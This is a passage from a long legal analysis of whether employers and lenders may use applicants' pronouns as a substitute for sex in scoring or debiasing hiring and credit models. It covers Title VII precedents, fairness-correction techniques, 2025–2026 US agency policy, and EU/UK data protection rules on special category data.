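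Disparate treatment has also become more important to plaintiffs as disparate impact has weakened. In *E.S. et al v. Regence BlueShield et al* (2024), the federal trial court for the Western District of Washington described the proxy theory from *Schmitt* as a form of intentional discrimination. A borrower who can no longer sue under Regulation B over a neutral criterion's effects can still argue that the criterion is a disguised protected attribute.

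### Do pronouns stand in for sex?

A court would very probably treat she/her and he/him as equivalent to sex. These pronouns and sex closely predict each other, and a company would struggle to name a purpose for using the pronouns that is independent of sex. Addressing people correctly in emails is a good reason to have a pronoun field, but not to score applicants by it.

If the company argues that pronouns made the model more accurate, it is relying on a defence that failed in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The employer in that case made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although the statistics were right, the Court held that the employer had discriminated, because Title VII protects individuals, and many women don't live longer than the average man.

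A cleverer defence starts from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. The Court asked whether the employer would have acted differently if the employee's sex were different and everything else were the same. An employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, fails this test.

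If a woman who entered she/her is rejected, the model would give her the same score if her sex were changed to male and her pronouns stayed the same. Taken literally, the test suggests that her pronouns caused the rejection and her sex didn't. But the test would also find no religious discrimination in the yarmulke tax, since a Christian who wore a yarmulke would have to pay it too. A more realistic comparison is with an equally qualified man who entered he/him, because most people's pronouns would change with their sex.

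Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *Bostock* also contains an example that fits the pronoun field well. In it, an employer's application form has a single box for people who are either Black or Catholic, and the employer rejects everyone who ticks it. The employer has broken the law even though it never learns any applicant's race or religion. Gorsuch then imagined a box for applicants who are "homosexual or transgender" and pointed out that nobody could write instructions for it without mentioning sex. Instructions for choosing between "she" and "he" would have much the same problem.

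The company also couldn't defend itself by pointing out that many women left the field blank. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), an employer refused to hire mothers of preschool children but hired fathers of preschool children. Most of the people it hired for the job were women, but the Supreme Court still held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for mothers of preschool children and another for fathers. Similarly, a company that treats some women fairly because it doesn't know their pronouns may still be discriminating against those whose pronouns it knows.

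### Isn't a pronoun a personal choice?

People choose whether to enter pronouns and which ones, so a company could argue that it is judging a choice. The best precedent for this argument is *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016). An Alabama company withdrew a job offer from Chastity Jones, a Black woman, after she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. The Eleventh Circuit ruled for the company, reasoning that Title VII covers racial traits that people can't change but not hairstyles they choose, even when a hairstyle is closely associated with a race. Many states have since banned discrimination over such hairstyles.

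But people choose to wear yarmulkes too. The company that turned Jones away could at least claim to dislike dreadlocks on anyone, but a manager who accepts he/him and rejects she/her can't claim to dislike pronouns in general. It is hard to see what the manager could object to other than the sex the pronouns indicate.

The argument works better for an employer that rejects everyone who lists pronouns. That rule would affect both men and women, so listing pronouns is a poor substitute for being a woman. Judging by the YouGov poll, the rule would also disadvantage Democrats, but Title VII doesn't cover political views. If the employer adopted the rule to keep transgender people out, however, the case would depend on intent, much like the Newport Beach case.

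Applicants who enter they/them have a different claim. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm refused to make Ann Hopkins a partner, and a colleague advised her to walk, talk and dress "more femininely". The Supreme Court held that an employer can't penalise a woman for not behaving as it thinks women should. An employer that expects women to use "she" and men to use "he", and penalises anyone who doesn't, arguably does the same thing.

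The employer couldn't defend itself by saying that it treats men and women who use "they" equally badly. The Court rejected that defense in *Bostock*, explaining that an employer that fires a woman for not being feminine enough and a man for not being masculine enough has discriminated against both. Still, the workers in *Bostock* were gay or transgender, and the Court didn't discuss non-binary people. The applicants whom employers turned away in Eames's experiment would have a good Title VII claim, but a less secure one than a woman whom a model marked down for entering she/her.

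### What *Skrmetti* changed

In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones for minors as treatment for gender dysphoria, distress caused by a mismatch between a person's gender identity and their sex. The law allows the same drugs for other conditions. Six justices concluded that it classifies patients by age and diagnosis, not by sex.

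The Court applied the *Bostock* test without deciding whether it governs constitutional cases. A transgender boy can't get testosterone for gender dysphoria in Tennessee. If his sex at birth were male, he still couldn't get it without a qualifying diagnosis, such as a congenital defect. In the Court's view, he is therefore denied testosterone because he lacks a qualifying diagnosis, not because of his sex or transgender status.

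In *Pritchard v. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Illinois* (2025), Judges Smith and Rawlinson disagreed about how far this reasoning extends. Blue Cross administered employers' health plans that excluded treatment for gender dysphoria. A trial judge ruled against Blue Cross before *Skrmetti*, and the Ninth Circuit told the judge to reconsider.

Writing for the court, Smith saw two ways the patients might still win. One patient, S.L., was a transgender girl with both gender dysphoria and unusually early puberty. Her mother said a representative had told her that Blue Cross would probably have covered puberty blockers for early puberty alone. Changing S.L.'s sex would therefore have changed the result. Rawlinson thought this reasoning contradicted the Supreme Court's example and objected to giving the trial judge such advice at all.

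The other legal theory was proxy discrimination. Blue Cross pointed out that the Supreme Court had found a "lack of identity" between being transgender and having the excluded diagnoses. Smith replied that an imperfect match weakens a proxy claim but doesn't defeat it, and noted that only transgender people have gender dysphoria. The court expressed no view on who should win.

*Skrmetti* therefore weakens one argument about pronouns. Smith read it to mean that a rule doesn't discriminate by sex merely because it refers to sex, at least in medicine, so a plaintiff can't rely solely on the fact that nobody can explain "she" without mentioning women. But a doctor may need to know why a patient wants testosterone, while a recruiter has no comparable reason to treat she/her and he/him applicants differently. Smith also wrote that discrimination based on transgender status is still discrimination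 based on sex, as the Court held in *Bostock*.

The Supreme Court has also taken up two cases on transgender athletes, *Little v. Hecox* and *West Virginia v. B.P.J.* They concern school sports rather than hiring, but a company defending a they/them penalty would need to read them alongside *Skrmetti*. These cases matter much less to the claim of a woman marked down for entering she/her, because she isn't asking the court to decide anything about transgender status.

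### Substitutes chosen to help a group

So far, the substitutes have mostly harmed the group they track. On 29 July 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi used the same reasoning against diversity programmes, in a memorandum to organisations that receive federal money on how the Justice Department interprets discrimination law.

According to the National Law Review, the memorandum treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an organisation uses them because they correlate with a protected characteristic, or to filter people by that characteristic. One example is a job advert that asks for "cultural competence", "lived experience" or "cross-cultural skills" to assess applicants' race or ethnicity. The memorandum permits the same requirements for some other purposes. Skadden's *Attorney General Issues Memorandum on Unlawful Discrimination for Recipients of Federal Funds* (2025) also lists recruiting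 in particular areas, asking for diversity statements, and asking applicants to describe obstacles they have overcome.

The Justice Department (2025) announced that organisations must not discriminate "no matter the program's labels, objectives, or intentions". Under this approach, good intentions don't help an employer that changes only the label, for example by replacing "we want more women" with "we want more people who use she/her".

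The CFPB's April 2026 rule on credit is similar. Under new comment 6(a)-2 in the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders remain liable for neutral criteria that function as proxies if they design or apply those criteria to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. Because the comment covers advantage as well as disadvantage, a bank that gives extra points to applicants from certain ZIP codes in order to approve more Black borrowers would be as exposed to liability as one that deducts points to approve fewer.

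The comment is the official interpretation of a binding regulation, although the lawsuit against the CFPB's rule could change that. The memorandum carries less legal weight. The law firm Debevoise's *Key Takeaways* (2025) describes it as a non-binding outline of the administration's views. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *What You Need to Know* (2025) reports civil rights groups' response that courts, not federal agencies, have the final say on what a statute means.

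An organisation with federal funding can't ignore it, however. The organisation could lose the money, and the Justice Department also plans to use the False Claims Act, according to Cooley's *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients* (2025). That law lets the government recover three times its losses from people who knowingly make false claims for federal money.

Courts have been more tolerant of neutral criteria adopted with diversity in mind. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), parents challenged a new admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia. The school had dropped its entrance exam, reserved places for the best students at each middle school, and given credit for factors such as family poverty. Asian American students' share of the offers fell from about 73% to 54%. The parents argued that the board had chosen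 these criteria to reduce that share.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the policy by two votes to one. Reviewers didn't know applicants' race, and Asian American students still received a larger share of the offers than of the applications. The majority also distinguished between trying to widen access by neutral means and trying to harm a particular group. The First Circuit also upheld a temporary plan that awarded most places at Boston's selective schools by grades within each ZIP code, even though two school committee members had exchanged hostile text messages about white residents.

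The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, though some justices wanted to, which leaves the rulings in place without endorsing them. In its 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, the Court had warned universities not to achieve indirectly what it had just forbidden. It still let them consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life, if they judged the courage or determination it revealed rather than the race itself. This exception is hard to distinguish from Bondi's "obstacles" example.

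These cases are little help to a company that wants to favour she/her applicants. Poor students of any race could benefit from Fairfax County's poverty factor, and strong students of any race could benefit from Boston's ZIP codes. A bonus for she/her goes almost entirely to women and excludes almost all men, so it is much closer to Guam's definition than to either school policy.

### Scoring applicants by their pronouns

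The company shouldn't use pronouns to score or select applicants. A model that lowers the scores of she/her applicants discriminates against women, and adding three points to their scores to close the gap discriminates against men. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII doesn't hold majority-group plaintiffs to a higher standard of proof.

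The company's good purpose isn't a defence. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker kept fertile women out of jobs that exposed them to lead, which can harm a fetus. The Court held that an openly discriminatory policy doesn't become neutral because the employer had no malevolent motive. A court that treats pronouns as a substitute for sex would presumably also apply Title VII's ban on adjusting test scores by sex. It's less clear whether a model's rating of an application counts as a "test", but if it doesn't, the general ban on sex discrimination still applies.

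One older decision supports the other side. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let a California county count sex as one factor in a promotion, under a formal plan, when none of its 238 skilled craft workers was a woman. The hiring company has no such plan, and the current Court has shown little sympathy for this reasoning. Even if the company had a qualifying plan, using pronouns instead of sex would add measurement error without adding legal protection.

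The least certain case is the one at the start of this section, where a developer left the field in and nobody asked the model to penalise women. Disparate treatment normally requires intent, which a learned weight does not have. The applicant could argue that the model's rule is the company's rule, and that a rule based on pronouns is openly based on sex under the *Pac. Shores Properties* definition. The company would argue that no person chose to treat women worse. That argument would be much weaker once the first test had shown the gap.

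It would also become weaker if the company had written down that it was using pronouns in place of gender. Suppose a manager emails the developer: "Legal says we can't use gender, so use pronouns instead." In a lawsuit over scoring, that sentence would help the applicant a great deal. It shows that the company picked pronouns because they track gender, which is the situation the Court left open in *Hazen Paper*, and it rules out an innocent purpose, such as writing polite emails. It also shows that the ban on using gender led directly to the use of pronouns. Similarly, Guam passed its new definition a month after the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule in Hawaii, and the Ninth Circuit treated the timing as confirmation that the change was cosmetic.

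The applicant wouldn't have to prove that her pronouns were the only reason, or even the main reason, for her rejection. Since 1991, Title VII has made an employer liable if sex was a motivating factor, even when other factors contributed. If the company could prove that it would have rejected her anyway, it would avoid damages but could still face a court order and have to pay her legal fees.

The same email would mean something different if the developer had only asked how to run the bias test, because there would be no discriminatory decision to explain. But the company would have to convince the applicant's lawyers that the pronouns never reached the model. A better instruction would specify what the data is for: "Use the pronoun file to measure selection rates after each round, and don't connect it to the scoring system."

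## May a US company use pronouns to correct a biased model?

Once the fairness team has reported an impact ratio of 0.75, the company has to act. Adding points to she/her applications would discriminate against men. But the company could switch to a model that has a smaller gap and never receives anyone's pronouns. American courts haven't settled whether that is lawful, but it probably is if the team makes the change before scoring the next applicants and the new model applies the same rule to everyone.

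Some correction techniques bring pronouns much closer to an individual applicant's result than others do.

| Technique | What the team does with the pronouns | Legal risk under Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a feature | Finds an input that contributes to the gap | Low |
| Choose among finished models | Compares the gaps of equally accurate models | Low to moderate |
| Add a fairness penalty | Steers training towards a smaller gap | Moderate to high, depending on its strength |
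| Set thresholds by group | Gives each group its own pass mark | Very high |

The risk levels are estimates, since the case law covers close equivalents of only the last technique.

### How the techniques work

**Dropping a feature.** Suppose the team traces part of the gap to the penalty for career breaks, deletes that feature, and retrains the model. The team used pronouns to find the problem, but it can justify the deletion without mentioning them. Career breaks did not affect anyone's chances with the recruiters, so the penalty only passed on the recruiters' bias.

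Kim's 2022 law review article *Race-Aware Algorithms* considers this kind of change lawful. In its example, supervisors give Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, and a developer removes the ratings from the training data. Some white employees might have done better under the old model, but they had no right to an unfair advantage.

Kim takes the same view of changing what a model predicts. One American healthcare algorithm measured medical need by medical spending. Black patients tend to use less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. When researchers had it predict chronic illness instead, the racial gap shrank substantially and the predictions remained strong. Similarly, an employer could predict which applicants would do the job well rather than which ones its recruiters would have picked.

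**Choosing among finished models.** The team trains many models and compares them on past applicants. Suppose three of them give these results:

| Model | Correct predictions of job performance | he/him rate | she/her rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 30% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| Replacement | 81% | 28% | 26% | 0.93 |
| Most balanced | 74% | 27% | 27% | 1.00 |

The replacement is as accurate as the original. Equalizing the rates in the most balanced model lowers accuracy by seven percentage points, so the company would struggle to argue that it had merely removed an unnecessary barrier.

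Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. They want the law to require a reasonable search. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, warn that such a model is hard to define precisely. For example, it is debatable whether a model with 80% accuracy and a ratio of 0.97 would be better than the replacement.

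**Adding a fairness penalty.** Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction errors. The team can make it reduce the gap as well:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × (difference between the he/him and she/her selection rates)

The team chooses λ, which sets how heavily training penalizes the gap between the rates. At zero, the gap has no effect on training. At a very high value, training pushes the rates toward equality almost regardless of how much accuracy is lost. The finished model runs without anyone's pronouns, but the pronouns used in training influenced all of its weights.

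This can have odd results. Suppose men score 3 points higher on average because they have more relevant experience. In the earlier example, 40% of women and 10% of men had taken a career break. A 10-point bonus for career breaks would raise women's average by 4 points and men's by 1, which closes the gap. But the bonus doesn't help the 60% of women who never took a break, and it helps the 10% of men who did. It also uses career breaks as a proxy for being a woman, which brings back the problem of proxy discrimination.

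Kim thinks the law on automated penalties is quite uncertain. A company is more vulnerable if it appears to want proportional results for their own sake, and less so if it can explain each change, for example by showing that a feature was unreliable.

**Setting thresholds by group.** The model scores everyone the same way, but applicants who use he/him need 70 points for an interview and applicants who use she/her need 66. A man with 68 points is rejected because of his pronouns, and the company can identify him by name. Few scholars defend this practice.

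Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes setting a separate risk threshold for each group from using group data to decide which factors to consider. For example, if stable housing predicts reoffending better for white defendants than for others, an algorithm could consider housing only for white defendants while applying the same risk threshold to everyone. Hellman thinks this second use is plausibly lawful because it makes the predictions more accurate for each group.

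Hellman was writing about race under the Constitution, mainly in criminal justice, and the idea does not apply well to hiring. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) describes a city whose written exam predicts success better for white firefighters and whose field test predicts it better for others. Bent concludes that Title VII would forbid the city from weighting the two tests differently by race, even though this would improve its predictions. A hiring model that interpreted career breaks differently based on the applicant's pronouns would face a similar objection.

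### The ban on adjusting test scores

Congress added the ban on score adjustments to Title VII in 1991, largely because of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a Labor Department test that helped state employment offices decide whom to refer for jobs. To avoid large racial gaps in referrals, the department converted each raw score into a percentile within the candidate's own racial group and made referrals by percentile. A score of 300 could put a white candidate in the 45th percentile and a Black candidate in the 83rd, as Bent recounts.

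The ban stops employers from using different cutoffs, adjusting scores or "otherwise alter[ing] the results" of employment-related tests because of race, sex or another listed characteristic. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has applied it even to an employer that might otherwise have had a valid affirmative action plan. Courts have made an exception for physical fitness. One upheld a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, reasoning that the two standards were equally demanding. An employer can't easily make that argument for a model that scores job applications.

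Bent argues that the ban doesn't cover machine learning models at all, because Congress used the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere in Title VII and the debates in 1991 were about ability tests. Kim is more cautious and suggests that the answer may depend on what the model scores. A model that scores work histories looks less like a test than one that scores a coding exercise or a recorded interview.

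The hiring model in the invented case scores application forms, so it may fall outside the ban on altering test results because of sex. But separate thresholds for men and women would still violate the general rule against treating people differently because of sex. The ban matters more for when the team corrects the model. Before the model has scored anyone, there are no results to alter. If the team sees 2,500 selections, dislikes the split between men and women and runs another model on the same applicants, a court could more easily decide that the team had altered the results because of sex.

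### One rule for everyone

The main argument for correction is that choosing a fair procedure is different from choosing people by sex. The replacement model would give a man and a woman with identical applications the same score. The team looked at group results when it chose the model, but an applicant's pronouns don't affect their score.

Kim points out that employers already do similar things lawfully, such as advertising more widely to attract more diverse applicants. This lowers the odds for everyone who would have applied anyway, but courts don't treat it as discrimination. Justice Anthony Kennedy similarly wrote in 2007 that a school board is aware of race when it considers local demographics in deciding where to build a school, but it doesn't assign any pupil by race.

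Black and colleagues apply this reasoning to models. A developer who compares the effects of several models isn't making a decision about any particular applicant. None of the unchosen models was the "correct" one, so nobody can reasonably expect the company to use a particular model. Kim co-wrote their article, so its agreement with *Race-Aware Algorithms* is not independent support.

Title VII also helps the company, because an employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap between groups. It would be strange if adopting that alternative also broke the law.

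### The firefighters' exam

The main case against correction is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Some had studied for months at considerable expense. All ten candidates who scored high enough for the lieutenant vacancies were white, as were seven of the nine who scored high enough for captain. The city feared a lawsuit from minority firefighters and threw out the results. Firefighters who had passed then sued.

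The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters because the city had rejected the results on the ground that the successful candidates were white, even though it wanted to avoid discrimination. An employer can take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A large gap isn't enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exam wasn't job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap, but it had strong evidence of neither.

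Bent thinks a fairness penalty would probably count as disparate treatment under *Ricci* unless the employer had a legal justification for it. The person who adds the penalty intends to narrow the gap between groups, even though the model itself has no intentions. A rejected applicant could also prove causation by having an expert remove the penalty and run the model again. If the model then selected him, he would have unusually clear evidence that the penalty kept him from getting an interview.

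Bent argues that many race-aware models could qualify as voluntary affirmative action plans, like the one in *Johnson*, if they correct a marked imbalance in a traditionally segregated job and don't unnecessarily harm other workers. This position is more favourable to employers than Chien and colleagues suggest when they place Bent among the scholars who consider such models unlawful. Kim argues that the analysis shouldn't start with affirmative action, because an employer that has only removed a source of bias hasn't discriminated and shouldn't need a special justification. The hiring company has no affirmative action plan, so it would have to rely on Kim's argument.

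*Ricci* also contains the passage that most helps the company. The Court wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. In 2011 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, similarly distinguished setting up a procedure for future candidates from throwing out the results of an existing one. But it suggested that the first might be a form of affirmative action, so an employer may have to justify a change even if it makes the change before giving the test.

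### *Students for Fair Admissions* and the federal view

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions policies at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that used race as "a determinative tip" for some applicants. The majority objected that the universities relied on stereotypes and judged applicants by their ancestry.

The decision may still matter to private companies, although Black and colleagues object that it interprets the Constitution, which doesn't bind private parties. Harvard is a private university, and the Court applied the constitutional standard to it through Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Title VII uses nearly identical language. The Constitution allows governments slightly more room to classify by sex than by race, but Title VII's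 general ban makes no such distinction, so it helps the company little that its problem concerns sex.

Black and colleagues have a better reply, which is that the facts differ. Harvard considered each applicant's race when deciding whether to admit them. The majority also seemed troubled that universities checked the racial make-up of provisionally admitted students and could then count race in deciding which of them to reject. A developer normally compares models using data on past applicants, whom the choice of model can't affect. This distinction disappears if the developer tries several models on current applicants and keeps the one that produces the best demographic split.

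Other scholars expect courts to be less forgiving. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) predict that courts will treat fairness techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action". They read the university cases as a ban on formal numerical weights for race, whatever the purpose. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, similarly compares a race-based adjustment inside an algorithm to a point system. Both comparisons fit separate thresholds very well, but they fit a choice between two finished models much less well because neither model gives weight to the applicant's group.

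The federal government now goes further than *Ricci* did. According to the CFPB, President Trump's 2025 order sought to end disparate-impact liability partly to avoid violating the Constitution and civil rights laws. The agency and the Justice Department argue that such liability wrongly pushes organisations to balance their results by group. If they are right, replacing a model because it selects too few women could itself be sex discrimination. Black and colleagues dismissed the constitutional attack on disparate impact as speculative in 2024, but two years later it is much closer to government policy.

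Federal agencies can't change Title VII, but their position makes an investigation or lawsuit more likely, especially if the company has said its goal is equal selection rates.

### Which side has the better case?

The two sides disagree partly about what to compare the new model with. Bent would run the model with and without the fairness penalty and see who loses an interview. Kim replies that there is no single model the company would have used otherwise. Different random samples of the same data can produce models that give the same person different results. In one study, removing just one person from the training data changed other people's results surprisingly often.

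That reply works well if the team compares twenty models before using any of them, but less well in the invented case, where the company already has a model. An expert could run the original and the replacement on the same 10,000 applications and list the he/him applicants who lost their places, at least sixty in all.

Kim's other point helps the company more. An applicant who filled in a form was not promised that a particular model would score it, whereas New Haven's firefighters had prepared for a specific exam under announced rules. A future applicant would have even less to complain about, because the original model would never have scored their application.

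The other disagreement is about accuracy. Bent assumes that a fairness constraint must make a model less accurate, so the fairer model wouldn't be an equally valid alternative. Black and colleagues argue that this trade-off is often absent in practice. A constraint can't improve the best possible score on the training data, but training rarely finds a single best model, and tiny differences in that score may not carry over to new applicants.

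If Black and colleagues are right, the search can produce the evidence that New Haven lacked. The original model has a ratio of 0.75 across thousands of applicants, and the company now knows of an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.93. If the company keeps the original, it could lose a disparate-impact case for refusing that alternative. So if a court decides that switching models requires a strong basis in evidence, the company can reasonably claim to have one.

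The case for choosing among equally accurate models therefore seems stronger than the case against it, at least before the model has scored anyone. A light fairness penalty may be defensible if it leads to a similar model and the team can explain what changed. But increasing the penalty until the rates match is close to setting a quota, and a court is unlikely to treat it differently because software made the adjustments.

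### Pronouns keep the purpose and add error

Using pronouns instead of gender doesn't make correction any more or less likely to be lawful. If correction is lawful because the final model applies one rule to everyone, the team could also have lawfully compared the models by gender. In *Ricci*, however, the Court looked at why the city acted. If correction is unlawful because the team set out to change how many men and women get interviews, the team had that same purpose when it compared he/him with she/her.

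Pronouns do make the correction less reliable, because blank fields can lead the team to the wrong model. Model B below is the one from the earlier example in which a fifth of the men and women declare their pronouns. Model A is an equally accurate alternative:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate for men, whether or not they declare | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate for women who declare | 48% | 50% |
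| Selection rate for women who leave it blank | 46% | 36% |
| Impact ratio in the pronoun data | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| True impact ratio | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Model B looks better on the pronoun data but is much worse for women. If the company chose it, the company would take on the legal risk of changing its model to help women and still have a ratio below the 0.8 warning line. It could then face claims from both men and women.

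A fairness penalty could make this worse because it trains the model to close the measured gap. If women who enter pronouns tend to be recent graduates, the model could close the gap by favouring recent graduates, without helping most women. The penalty would also leave out the 200 applicants who entered they/them or another answer.

The errors could also hurt the company in court. To show a strong basis in evidence, it would have to rely on figures that exclude 4,000 of its 10,000 applicants, even though the same form had a gender field that the company didn't use. Opposing lawyers would ask why it made an employment decision on the weaker data.

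### Credit programmes for particular groups

ECOA, the credit discrimination law, allows special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. The old version of Regulation B let a for-profit lender limit such a programme to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex. The lender needed a written plan, and those people had to be likely to get no credit, or worse terms, under its normal standards.

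Under the CFPB's April 2026 rule, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the shared characteristic, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. They can still use some other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise not get the credit because of that characteristic. Showing that people in the group would probably be refused or get worse terms is no longer enough.

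A bank might try to keep a loan programme for women by offering it to "customers who use she/her" instead. This would very probably fail under the same rule's comment on intentional proxies, because the programme's only apparent purpose is to reach women, although Cooley doesn't describe a separate ban on substitutes in these programmes. A programme for people with low incomes or short credit histories would be much safer, provided the lender wanted to help those people and hadn't picked the criteria to reach a particular sex or race.

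These programmes determine who can get a loan, so they are closer to separate thresholds than to a choice between models. Lenders may still look for a less discriminatory credit model under the new limits, although they no longer have a disparate-impact reason to do so under Regulation B.

### What the fairness team may do

The team may use group data to find a better model for the next hiring round, and it should use the gender field rather than pronouns. Using pronouns wouldn't be unlawful in itself, but it could lead the team to the wrong model without giving the company any extra protection.

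The team should start by looking for inputs that are hard to justify, such as career breaks, and check whether the model is predicting the right thing. If a gap remains, the team can compare several models on past applicants. It should set a minimum accuracy in advance, then pick the model with the smallest gap among those that meet it. This is easier to defend than training until the ratio passes 0.8, because that makes the ratio look like a quota.

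The company shouldn't apply the replacement to the 10,000 people the original model has already scored, at least not without specific legal advice. If it has told the 2,500 selected applicants that they have interviews, taking some of those interviews away would closely resemble what New Haven did. Interviewing more people would be less harmful, but choosing them by sex or pronouns would still be discrimination.

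A man who applies in the next round and is rejected could still sue. The company could show that the model never received his sex or pronouns, that it predicted job performance as well as the old model, and that a woman with the same application would also have been rejected. He could answer that the company chose the model partly because it would select more women. No ruling yet guarantees that the company would win, but its position would be far stronger than if it had lowered the pass mark for she/her applicants.

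## Are pronouns sensitive data in EU and UK law?

If the employer in the invented case also recruits in Paris and London, the fairness team must comply with data protection law before it compares selection rates. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under Article 9 of both, a company can't use certain sensitive information unless an exception applies.

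Gender is not on the Article 9 list, though teams often assume it is. The list covers data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call all of this special category data. Sex and age are also missing from the list, even though discrimination law protects people on the basis of both.

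A company that wants to compare men's and women's selection rates therefore needs only one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, such as its legitimate interests. To compare ethnic groups, it also needs an Article 9 exception. Explicit consent is one such exception, but regulators doubt that job applicants can consent freely, since applicants may worry that refusing will hurt their chances. So the usual reason for avoiding the real attribute is much weaker for gender than for ethnicity, and pronouns can be more sensitive than the gender field they replace.

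### When pronouns reveal more than gender

The company learns little more from "she/her" alone than from a tick next to "woman", but combining pronouns with other records can reveal more. Suppose the earlier training data records the sex at birth of its 2,000 past applicants. Comparing that column with the pronouns picks out 40 people recorded as female who entered he/him and 40 recorded as male who entered she/her. Some may have clicked the wrong option, but many are probably transgender, and the company could not have identified them from either column alone. "They/them" can suggest that someone is non-binary even without a second column.

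Article 9 doesn't mention transgender status, and whether that status counts as health data is unsettled. A record of hormone treatment or surgery clearly counts, and a status that suggests such treatment might indirectly reveal health data. But many transgender people have no treatment, and the World Health Organization stopped classifying being transgender as a mental disorder in the disease classification it adopted in 2019.

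A cautious company would treat a list of apparent mismatches as special category data. If it only wants to know how often pronouns match gender, it can count the matches without saving the joined records. This reduces the risk of a leak, although the law still covers the comparison. In the UK, an employer or prospective employer that discloses the gender history of someone with a gender recognition certificate may commit a crime.

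### Data that "reveals" a sensitive trait

The word "revealing" in Article 9 is important for substitutes. In case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published information from these declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Names aren't on the Article 9 list, but a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the Court ruled in August 2022 that publishing the names counted as processing special category data.

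Two later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta's tracking of visits to other websites, the Court said that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it held that online orders for non-prescription medicines are health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else.

*Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act* (Papageorgiou, 2024) applies the broad reading to fairness testing, though it attributes that reading to a 2017 case about exam answers. For example, surnames and postcodes are ordinary data in most uses, but they can become special category data when a team uses them to estimate someone's ethnicity.

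The estimate is a second piece of personal data, comparable to an opinion about the person. Papageorgiou argues that it is special category data even if it is wrong. Data protection law lets people challenge false information about themselves, so it has to cover false information. The position is less clear if the team estimates only a figure for the whole group, such as the percentage of applicants who are women, without labelling any individual.

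Many scholars would prefer a narrower rule. With enough computing power, almost any data can reveal a sensitive trait, including Facebook likes, so the broad reading could turn most personal data into special category data. Some scholars would treat data as special category only if the company intends to infer a sensitive trait from it. As Papageorgiou points out, this wouldn't help a team that estimates people's ethnicity to test for bias, because the team intends to make that inference.

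Others would treat data as sensitive only if it supports a reliable inference. This could help a team with a poor estimator, but it has the odd result that people get less protection when the software mislabels more of them. In its 2023 and 2024 rulings, the Court also left little room for either limit, although it didn't specify how probable an inference must be.

Even on the broad reading, data is sensitive only if it reveals something on the list of special categories. Gender isn't on that list, so "she/her" isn't sensitive just because it reveals gender, however accurately.

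| What the team holds | Is it special category data in the EU? |
|---|---|
| A gender field | No |
| she/her or he/him alone | Almost certainly not |
| they/them | Probably not, but unsettled |
| Pronouns joined to sex at birth | Possibly, if the result reveals health data |
| An ethnicity field | Yes |
| Surnames used to estimate ethnicity | Very probably |

### Asking for "Monsieur" or "Madame"

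Data outside Article 9 still needs a good justification. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to buy a ticket. The association Mousse complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint. Mousse challenged the decision in a French court, which asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

In *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), SNCF Connect* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a title as personal data that corresponds to a male or female gender identity. The Court applied the ordinary rules in Articles 5 and 6 and didn't mention Article 9. Nobody had asked it about Article 9, so the judgment doesn't settle whether titles are sensitive data, but it is consistent with treating them as ordinary data.

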